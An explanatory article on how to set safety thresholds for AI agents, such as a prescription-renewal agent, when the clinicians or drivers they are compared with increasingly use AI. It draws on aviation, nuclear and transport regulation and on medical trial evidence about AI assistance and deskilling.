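# Setting safety thresholds for AI agents when the people they are compared with also use AI

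## What does it mean to require an AI agent to be as safe as a person?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions to complete a task, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents can change computer code, drive cars or handle a patient's request for more medicine. When an agent takes over work that people have done, it is natural to require that it be at least as safe as they are. But many of those people now use AI tools in the same work, and their error rates change as the tools improve. The requirement therefore means little unless it specifies which people the agent is compared with, and at what date.

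Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, counted in tasks, hours or miles. A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure. The comparator is the person, team or system used as the benchmark for the agent's safety. A threshold is the highest level of risk at which an agent may operate.

Suppose a clinic wants an AI agent to renew repeat prescriptions. The agent receives a patient's request, checks the medical record, dose, recent test results and other medicines, then issues the renewal or passes the request to a clinician. A serious error is a renewal that could badly harm the patient, such as one that continues a drug after the patient's kidneys have begun to fail. The agent makes 6 serious errors per 10,000 renewals. Renewals are the exposure, and 6 per 10,000 is the harm rate. A group of clinics that handles a million renewals a year would expect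 600 serious errors from the agent. This example is invented, including the figures used later.

Whether 6 is low enough depends on whether the threshold is absolute or relative. An absolute threshold applies however well or badly anyone else does the job. A relative threshold depends on a comparator's performance, so it can change when that performance does.

### Absolute limits

Civil aviation has perhaps the best-known absolute limit. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to makers of large airplanes, sets lower maximum probabilities for failures with worse consequences. A failure that causes passengers physical distress, possibly with injuries, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. A failure that causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane, must have a probability on the order of one in a billion or less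 per flight hour, and no single fault may be able to cause it. The rate is the expected number of such failures over the operating life of all airplanes of that type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. The calculation is the same as for the prescription agent, except that engineers predict the failures from the design instead of counting them.

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each possible catastrophic failure of an airplane's systems, not to the airplane as a whole. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all the systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each gets a hundredth of that allowance, or one in a billion hours.

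The figure also leaves out pilots' errors. The FAA says that putting probabilities on the errors of crew or maintenance staff is "not currently considered feasible". Manufacturers may instead assume that the crew will respond correctly, provided that the warning is recognizable and the workload is not excessive. This limits how far aviation's method can be used to set safety thresholds for AI agents, because the agent in the clinic reads a record and makes a judgment, which is closer to a pilot's work than to a hydraulic pump's. Even for equipment, the FAA treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgment.

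British nuclear regulation states its main accident limits as the yearly risk to an individual. In *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats a risk of death from radiation accidents at a site as unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year for any person, on or off the site. Below 1 in a million a year, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable and generally stops seeking improvements. Most of the industry's activities fall between these limits, in the range ONR calls tolerable. ONR uses "tolerate" to mean living with a risk for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, whereas "accept" means being content with the risk as it stands. For accidents that could kill 100 people or more, the corresponding limits are stricter, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

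Most of these limits are policy, not law, and are under review. In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent expert panel would examine how regulators and industry interpret the framework. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps both figures for an individual's risk of death from accidents. ONR (2026) intends to update the framework after the panel reports.

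The law requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which people in the industry usually call keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* reduces this to two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why should the operator not do it?

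No court has settled how far the cost of a safety measure must exceed its benefit to count as grossly disproportionate. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, John Locke, a former head of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. At a factor of ten, an operator would have to spend £9 million on a measure that prevents £1 million of expected harm. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether the operator can afford it.

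The ALARP duty applies at every level of risk, even below 1 in a million. It can also become stricter over time. ONR's inspectors start from current good practice, which changes with technology and experience, and they expect operators to compare old plants with modern standards. Under a similar duty, the clinic would have to add a cheap extra check of kidney tests if it would halve the errors, even if 6 errors already fell below some limit.

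The absolute limits in both industries are partly based on comparisons. When the FAA began to assign probabilities to system failures in 1982, it mainly aimed to keep the growing number of safety-critical systems from making a catastrophic accident more likely. The British framework drew on actual industrial information. ONR describes unacceptable risks as too high even for people in the most dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing and mining, and broadly acceptable risks as similar to those of crossing the road. The limits are still absolute because they don't change when fishing becomes safer unless a regulator decides to change them.

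### Relative limits and marginal risk

Applying an absolute limit requires an estimate of absolute risk, and regulators with decades of practice sometimes decline to make one. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rules because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. ONR does not use numerical risk estimates for security, where the threat is an adversary who plans. It also warns that the probabilities of rare, severe accidents are very hard to estimate because there is little history of them. The prescription agent would face at least one of these problems, since some patients will try to trick it into renewing a drug they should not have, and how often they try will depend on how often they succeed.

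Even without tricksters, the estimate can be too loose to use. Suppose that a patient gets twelve renewals a year from the agent. The chance of a serious error in a year is about 12 × 6/10,000, or 0.7%. To turn this into a yearly risk of death, the clinic needs to know what share of serious errors kill the patient:

- If the share is 1 in 10,000, the patient's risk of death is about 0.7 in a million a year, which is broadly acceptable by ONR's figures.
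- If it is 1 in 1,000, the risk is about 7 in a million, which is tolerable.
- If it is 1 in 50, the risk is about 1.4 in 10,000, which is unacceptable.

The nuclear limits were never meant for prescriptions, though the general British framework behind them uses the same two figures for members of the public. Even with other limits, the verdict would depend on a number that the clinic may have no good way to measure.

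Comparing the agent with people avoids much of this. Suppose that clinicians working without AI, the unaided baseline, make 10 serious errors per 10,000 renewals. If an unknown share *q* of serious errors are fatal, the agent's 6 errors per 10,000 renewals cause 6*q* deaths and the clinicians' 10 errors cause 10*q*. The agent therefore causes 40% fewer deaths whatever *q* is.

This works only if *q* is the same for both, and it may not be. The agent might make fewer but stranger mistakes, which pharmacists and patients are less likely to catch. If its errors were more than about 1.7 times as deadly as the clinicians' (10 divided by 6), the agent would cause more deaths despite making fewer errors.

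The usual name for the quantity in such comparisons is marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new system and the risk under a stated baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the new system − baseline risk

Against unaided clinicians, the agent's marginal risk is 6 − 10 = −4 serious errors per 10,000 renewals. A relative limit puts a cap on this difference:

agent's harm rate − comparator's harm rate ≤ margin

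If the margin is zero, the agent must be at least as safe as a person. A positive margin allows the agent to be somewhat worse. Medical regulators allow such a margin for some new treatments and call it a non-inferiority margin.

European transport regulation has a relative rule of this kind, called GAMAB (French for "overall at least as good"). Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that it requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. They find that developers of the most advanced AI systems also increasingly rely on marginal risk, but use different baselines, including human performance. When these developers set their own thresholds, they mostly state them as capabilities, or what a model can do, and seldom as a likelihood and severity of harm. This is some evidence that the absolute estimates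 are hard to make for AI, but it doesn't show that the comparisons are sound.

A relative limit also permits a high level of risk when the comparator performs badly. If clinicians made 100 serious errors per 10,000 renewals, an agent that made 90 would pass. A regulator can guard against this with an absolute ceiling, a limit on risk that applies however badly the comparator performs. A very safe agent can also fail a relative limit because the people it would replace are even safer.

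### One agent, two verdicts

The clinicians in the example have so far worked without AI. Suppose they now get a tool that reads the record alongside them and flags likely problems. With it, they make 4 serious errors per 10,000 renewals. This AI-assisted baseline falls by 30% from each year to the next as the tool and the clinicians' use of it improve. The agent's error rate stays at 6 per 10,000 if its developer doesn't change it.

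| Comparator | Comparator's serious errors per 10,000 renewals | Agent's marginal risk | Result with a margin of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided clinicians | 10 | −4 | Pass |
| AI-assisted clinicians, now | 4 | +2 | Fail |
| AI-assisted clinicians, in one year | 2.8 | +3.2 | Fail |
| AI-assisted clinicians, in two years | 1.96 | +4.04 | Fail |

The agent is the same in every row. Its developer could truthfully advertise that it makes 40% fewer serious errors than clinicians do, and a critic could truthfully reply that it makes 50% more. Both claims are incomplete because neither specifies which clinicians the agent is being compared with.

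Anyone who writes a rule that the agent must be "as safe as a clinician" therefore has to choose a comparator, a margin, a standard of evidence and a date for the baseline. The table shows how the result depends on the comparator. The margin can also reverse the result. Compared with today's AI-assisted clinicians, the agent just passes with a margin of 2 errors per 10,000 but fails with a margin of 1.

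Evidence matters because the example assumes the true error rates are known, but a real clinic can only count errors. If the agent made 6 serious errors in a trial of 10,000 renewals, its true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 13 per 10,000 (a 95% confidence interval, which treats the errors as independent). That range includes the rates of both groups of clinicians, 4 and 10, so a trial of this size could not show whether the agent was better or worse than either group.

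The date is the easiest choice for a rule-writer to overlook. An allowance of 2 that lets the agent pass today would not be enough in a year, when the AI-assisted clinicians' rate is 2.8 and the agent could make at most 4.8 errors per 10,000. Or suppose the rule has no allowance, and the developer spends the year bringing the agent down from 6 errors to 4. The improved agent would pass against a fixed baseline, which keeps the clinicians' rate from the day the work began, but fail against a rolling baseline, for which someone measures the clinicians again at intervals.

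## How much does AI assistance change human performance?

In the prescription example, an AI tool cuts clinicians' serious errors from 10 to 4 per 10,000 renewals, a fall of 60%. Trials in medicine have mostly found smaller gains, and some have found none. If the tool cut errors by only a quarter, to 7.5, the agent, which makes 6, would be safer than clinicians with the tool as well as those without it.

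Ideally, a study would score people alone, people with AI and AI alone on the same cases. Comparing the first two scores shows how much AI changes the human baseline, and comparing the last two shows whether people improve on the AI's own results.

### Breast cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast X-rays read with or without AI. In the control group, radiologists read each X-ray twice, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system sorted the X-rays into those that needed one reading and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

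*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. But finding more cancers may not prevent more harm, because some of the extra ones might never have made the woman ill. A better measure of harm is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

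*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. AI-supported reading narrowly met the trial's non-inferiority margin of 20%.

The radiologists' sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The share they missed therefore fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%. This fall is larger than the 12% fall in interval cancers because sensitivity counts every extra cancer found as a success, including any that were harmless. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear, so false alarms did not increase. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from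 breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

MASAI had no group in which AI read the X-rays alone, so it cannot show what the radiologists contributed. As well as adding AI, the trial changed the screening process, and many X-rays got one human reading instead of two. A regulator who chose "AI-assisted radiologists" as a comparator would be adopting that whole arrangement, including the reduction in radiologists' work.

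### Diagnosis with language models

Researchers have scored all three conditions for language models. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Half had only their usual reference sources, and the other half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4.

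Graders did not know who had written which answers. The median score was 74% for physicians without GPT-4 and 76% for those with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The 92% should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, whereas the physicians used it however they liked. Clinicians had already picked out and summarized the facts of each case, which is a large part of a doctor's job. The researchers ran GPT-4 on the cases only three times, so its estimated advantage over physicians working without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points.

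Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to close the gap by changing how physicians and the model worked together. They gave the same cases to 70 physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. A customized GPT-4 made its own diagnosis, compared it with the physician's and listed where they agreed and disagreed. One group of physicians scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Another group, which consulted the AI from the start, scored 85%. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's summary and 87% according to its results. Its score did not differ significantly from those of the assisted physicians.

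Both trials used versions of GPT-4, so much of the improvement probably came from how the physicians used it, although the versions may have differed. An "AI-assisted baseline" is therefore incomplete without a description of the workflow. Unaided scores also need a description of the participants' usual AI use. In the group that first worked alone, 42% of the physicians said they used generative AI frequently, so the group's 75% score partly reflects regular AI users working temporarily without it.

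If we count lost points as errors, AI reduced physicians' errors by about 8% in the first trial and by 28% to 40% in the second. This is a rough estimate because a physician can lose a point for omitting a useful test that would not have changed the patient's treatment. The effect of AI also depends on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 92 physicians decided what to do for patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

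*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across many kinds of work. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that scored people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. So AI assistance usually raises the human standard, but a capable agent may still beat assisted people because they sometimes reject its good advice.

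Sánchez's review covers research up to August 2026 but does not pool the results. Sánchez concludes that AI has improved clinicians' performance in narrow detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about diagnosis rests on the 2024 diagnosis trial alone, partly because the review excludes preprints such as Everett and colleagues' study. It looks too pessimistic once that study is included. Clinicians can now use much stronger models than GPT-4, so the scores from these trials are a poor guide to the AI-assisted baseline in late 2026.

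### When the tool is wrong

Average scores can hide large losses on cases where the AI is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong. The experiment therefore shows radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

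A missing warning can be similarly harmful. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to flag. Their median sensitivity on these cases was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by researchers who test teams of people and AI, describes the same asymmetry in nursing. About 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses judged how worried to be about ten past intensive-care patients. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

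Training may not be enough to prevent flawed AI advice from worsening people's performance. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately flawed advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received its normal advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

In the prescription example, if the tool doesn't flag a patient's failing kidneys, a clinician using it may be less likely to notice them than one working without it. Many of the 4 errors that remain per 10,000 could be of this kind. An agent built on the same model would probably miss the problem in many of the same patients. It could then match the comparator's error rate while neither the agent nor the clinicians caught the errors they shared.

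### Can people get worse at working without AI?

The clinicians' unaided rate of 10 errors per 10,000 could rise if they come to rely on the tool and then have to work without it. The best-known evidence for such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

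Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The detector was on some days and off on others. In the three months before it was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, on days when it was off, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

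The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the detector, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the four centers used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

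Some of the evidence points toward deskilling. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen if nothing else had changed. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the fall was largest at the center with the highest starting rate, as one would expect if that center had happened to have a few unusually good months. Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

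The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the detector on. AI therefore appears to help when compared with their unaided rate at the time (22.4%), but not when compared with their rate before it was introduced (28.4%), although the latter difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in the same way. If doctors in a trial use AI for only some patients, their unaided examinations may be worse than they were before AI was introduced.

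Later studies have not found the same fall, though none repeats the Polish study exactly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so only the changes along each row can be compared.

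| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Of the Norwegian doctors, only the less experienced found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

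The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. That would not help much in setting a threshold, because clinicians who have a useful tool will mostly keep it. Their unaided performance matters on the days when the tool breaks down or somebody tests them without it, and the Polish study comes closer to that situation.

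*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 examinations that used AI with 2,356 similar ones that did not. Doctors' adenoma detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced. However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that the study recruited patients over three years, long enough for doctors to improve through practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

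A much larger US study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), had the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. It compared 42 veterans' facilities, randomly chosen to receive AI detectors, with 97 that did not receive them. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. This is good evidence that the detectors helped in routine care, but the study could not measure deskilling because the records did not show which examinations had used AI.

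Deskilling is a plausible risk, with one worrying study behind it so far. If it is real, it makes a relative limit easier to pass. Suppose clinicians' unaided error rate rises from 10 to 12 per 10,000 once they are used to the tool. An agent that makes 11 errors per 10,000 would fail against the old baseline but pass against the new one, even though it is no safer than before.

### How adoption moves the average

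Average performance can change even if nobody's skill does, because more people get the tool. The US study's first author told GI & Hepatology News in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* that the Veterans Health Administration decided, after seeing the results, to buy detectors for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. The 51.1% detection rate at facilities without AI described ordinary care there only until that decision.

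In the prescription example, let *a* be the share of clinicians who use AI. They make 4 serious errors per 10,000 renewals, and the rest make 10. If all clinicians handle the same number of renewals, the average is:

10(1 − *a*) + 4*a* = 10 − 6*a*

At 50% adoption, the average is 7 errors, so an agent that makes 6 passes if the required margin is zero. At 75%, the average is 5.5 and the same agent fails. The result changes at an adoption rate of two-thirds, where 10 − 6*a* = 6.

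The tool in the example also improves, cutting the errors of the clinicians who use it by 30% a year. The table shows the average number of errors per 10,000 renewals for all clinicians:

| Clinicians using AI | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.5 | 8.2 | 7.99 |
| 50% | 7 | 6.4 | 5.98 |
| 75% | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.97 |
| Adoption above which the agent fails | 67% | 56% | 50% |

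If adoption stayed at 50%, the agent would pass now and in a year, but fail in two years by 0.02 errors per 10,000. No clinic could measure so small a difference, but under a rule with a sharp cutoff it would still determine whether the agent passes.

Real adoption figures are harder to use than *a*. The average depends on the share of renewals handled with AI, not the share of clinicians who use it. If half the clinicians use AI but handle three-quarters of the renewals, the average is 5.5 and the agent already fails. Clinicians who have a tool also don't always use it. In a survey of 124 doctors in the veterans' study, about three-quarters said they used the detector in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, so a regulator who counted purchases would somewhat overstate its use.

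The formula also holds only if AI would help the remaining clinicians as much as it has helped those who already use it. In the veterans' colonoscopy study, detection improved at every level of starting skill, but in the Norwegian one, only the less experienced doctors improved. If the clinicians who make the most errors adopt the tool first and benefit the most, the average error rate will fall quickly at first and then level off.

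The result depends most on how much the tool helps. If it cuts a clinician's errors by a fraction *r*, the average is 10(1 − *ra*), and the agent fails only when *ra* is greater than 0.4. With the example's 60% reduction, it fails when more than two-thirds of clinicians use the tool. With a reduction of a quarter, like the fall in missed cancers in MASAI, the agent would pass even if every clinician used the tool.

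## Which human should set the bar?

"As safe as a clinician" could refer to the average clinician, a careful and competent one, or the best one available. It could mean clinicians with AI or without it, or whoever would handle the renewals if the agent did not. To compare these options, the prescription example needs a few more invented figures:

- Clinicians without AI average 10 serious errors per 10,000 renewals, but they are not all alike. Nine in ten are careful and competent, and make 5. The rest are careless, exhausted or badly trained, and make 55.
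- The best clinicians, using the AI tool, make 2.
- Where no clinician is available, some patients run out of medicine. This seriously harms 30 patients per 10,000 requests.

| Comparator | Serious harms per 10,000 requests | Result for the agent (6) with a margin of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Average clinician without AI | 10 | Pass |
| Careful and competent clinician without AI | 5 | Fail |
| Average of all clinicians, if half use AI | 7 | Pass |
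| Average clinician with AI | 4 | Fail |
| Best clinicians with AI | 2 | Fail |
| Nobody | 30 | Pass |

Better measurement cannot settle which row to use. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that criteria for acceptable risk can reflect an ethical view that people rarely make explicit. A rule-writer who wants the least total harm will compare the agent with whomever it replaces. One who believes that every patient is entitled to competent care may insist on comparing it with the careful clinician, even if that means rejecting an agent that would reduce total harm.

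### The average worker or the careful one

If an agent takes over a random share of the work, total harm falls whenever the agent's harm rate is below the average worker's. The average is therefore a natural bar for anyone who wants to minimize harm. It is also easy to measure, because nobody has to decide which workers to include.

But a few bad workers can make an average easy to beat. The agent is safer than unaided clinicians are on average, but more dangerous than nine out of ten of them. If it replaced them all, the harm rate would fall from 10 to 6, but most patients would be slightly worse off. Replacing only the worst tenth of clinicians would bring the rate down to 5.1.

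Comparing the agent with a careful, competent worker avoids this problem by leaving out the bad workers. It also matches what we already ask of people. A driving examiner does not pass a learner who speeds just because many drivers speed. However, this standard can block an agent that would do a lot of good. An agent that made 5.5 errors would fail, even though replacing all the unaided clinicians with it would cut serious errors by 45%.

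### What the law asks of automated vehicles

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The draft principles in the UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a June consultation paper, make matching the safety of careful and competent drivers the minimum standard.

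The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. The UK Government argues that its chosen standard is already stricter than the average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. It rejects a higher standard because nobody has defined one that a regulator could measure, and because going beyond international rules would probably delay the vehicles and their safety benefits.

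The draft describes careful driving as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing safely with other road users and adapting to conditions. It sets no numerical target, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government expects early British deployments to be too small to test whether such a target is met, and collision rates vary between types of road. The Dutch vehicle authority takes a similar approach to automated lane-keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

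The government assumes that a vehicle that behaves like a careful driver will be about as safe as one. The assumption is plausible for people, since someone who handles a test route well can usually handle other roads. It is less certain for machines, and the consultation paper warns that self-driving vehicles may drive differently from people and introduce different risks. A clinic would face the same problem if it approved the prescription agent because the agent checked the right boxes in the record.

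The behavioral standard also doesn't specify how much technology the careful driver has. Under the draft, any data from human drivers should represent people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, but it doesn't specify whether their cars brake automatically in an emergency. The Act's second aim is harder to satisfy with an old baseline, because that aim compares roads with self-driving vehicles to the same roads without them. The government already plans to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65% by 2035, so roads without self-driving vehicles should be getting safer too.

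The United Nations has drafted almost the same standard. Its draft regulation on automated driving systems requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", according to the UK Government. The UN sent the draft to the countries in its vehicle-standards agreement on July 30, 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026). Manufacturers will also have to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on real roads (UN News, 2026).

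The phrase "competent and careful" still allows different comparators. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance that would ask each manufacturer to explain how it applies the standard (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). One manufacturer could compare its vehicle with a model of a reference driver and another could use a list of behaviors, so two vehicles could satisfy the same rule by passing different tests.

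Under the rail principle GAMAB, the comparator need not involve a human. French law applies a version called GAME ("globally at least equivalent") to urban rail and secondary railways.

The same principle now covers automated road transport. STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), from the French agency that oversees the safety of guided transport, explains how operators can show that they comply. They start with any regulation or technical standard that applies. If there is none, they can compare the new system with an existing one or carry out a detailed risk analysis.

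For that comparison, the guide normally requires the reference system to be another automated road system with at least two years in operation and a good record. Operators must also take into account how technical standards have changed since that system was designed. A system with a poor safety record cannot serve as a reference, so an operator cannot pass by matching a dangerous system. "Globally" means that a strength in one part of a system can make up for a weakness in another, if the operator can justify it.

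Under a similar rule for prescriptions, a regulator would compare the agent with an earlier agent that had worked well for two years. The first agent would have no earlier one to be compared with, so it would need its own risk analysis.

### With or without AI?

The unaided baseline shows whether an agent improves on the way people worked before AI. It also gives developers a fixed target, and it reflects actual practice in clinics that have no AI tool. But it is a poor standard once most clinicians have one, because an agent can pass and still make more errors than clinicians who use AI.

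The AI-assisted baseline prevents that, because it describes the care that patients would otherwise get. But it can keep the agent out of a clinic where nobody has the tool, even if the agent would reduce errors there. It also gives a company that sells both the tool and the agent a reason not to improve the tool, since each improvement would make the agent harder to approve.

Some would go further and require the agent to match the best clinicians. If a clinic can provide care with 2 errors per 10,000, it is hard to explain to a patient why they should accept 6. But the best clinicians can't see every patient, and rejecting the agent would not give the others the same level of care.

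The best clinicians are also hard to identify. Suppose every clinician has the same true rate of 10 errors per 10,000 renewals and handles 2,000 renewals a year. Each would make two errors a year on average, but about 14% would make none, by luck. If a regulator set the bar at those perfect records, the same clinicians would probably miss it the following year.

### Who would otherwise do the work?

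The last candidate is whoever the agent would actually replace. In a group of clinics that handles a million renewals a year, the agent would add 200 serious errors if it replaced AI-assisted clinicians, but prevent 400 if it replaced unaided ones. If the requests would otherwise go unanswered, it would prevent 2,400 serious harms.

This argument from displacement is persuasive because it counts what actually happens to patients. It also shows that a regulator has better options than approving or refusing the agent everywhere. Suppose that AI-assisted clinicians can handle 90% of requests and nobody can handle the other 10%:

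| Policy | Serious harms per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Refuse the agent | 6.6 |
| Use the agent for every request | 6 |
| Use the agent only where no clinician is available | 4.2 |

Using the agent everywhere is slightly safer than not using it at all, even though it is worse than the clinicians it mostly replaces. But using it only for requests that would otherwise go unanswered is much safer than either.

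In practice the restriction may be hard to maintain. A clinic that has the agent may stop hiring clinicians, so that none is available because of the agent. A badly run clinic would also face a lower bar than a good one, so its patients would get worse care. A regulator could reduce both problems by basing the bar on what the clinic could reasonably provide instead of on its current staffing. For example, if the clinicians work without the AI tool, buying it for them would prevent more errors than replacing them with the agent.

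French transport rules explicitly reject one form of the displacement argument. Under STRMTG's guide, an operator cannot count any safety benefit to passengers who switch from ordinary road transport to the automated service. The service must still be safe enough, even if switching makes those passengers safer.

### The cost of waiting

Displacement also matters over time, because a higher bar usually means a longer wait. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model of US road deaths by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the policy institute RAND. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and improve to about 90% safer by 2035. In another, regulators keep them off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect.

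By 2070, the cars save 1.1 million lives in the first scenario and 580,000 in the second, although people adopt them faster in the second. Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most, partly because Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars would improve faster when they drove more miles.

No such car went on sale in 2020, but the argument doesn't depend on the date. It is a strong case against demanding near-perfection but a weaker one for using the average driver as the standard, because the two scenarios are so far apart that many sensible standards lie between them. Kalra thought the right standard was probably one of these, because a crash could cause a backlash that halted the industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a self-driving company and said this had not influenced the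 research.

One reply is that early deployment may crowd out better help for people. The RAND model allows for changes in the safety of ordinary cars, but treats them as an assumption in each future scenario. If early sales of self-driving cars led manufacturers to spend less on driver assistance, the benefits of early deployment would be smaller.

The prescription example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a clinic can afford either the agent or the tool, and that once the agent is in use, its error rate halves every year. Errors with the tool fall by 30% a year, as before.

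| Year of use | Agent | AI-assisted clinicians | Agent's total so far | Clinicians' total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.96 | 10.5 | 8.76 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 11.81 | 11.76 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 11.91 | 12.24 |

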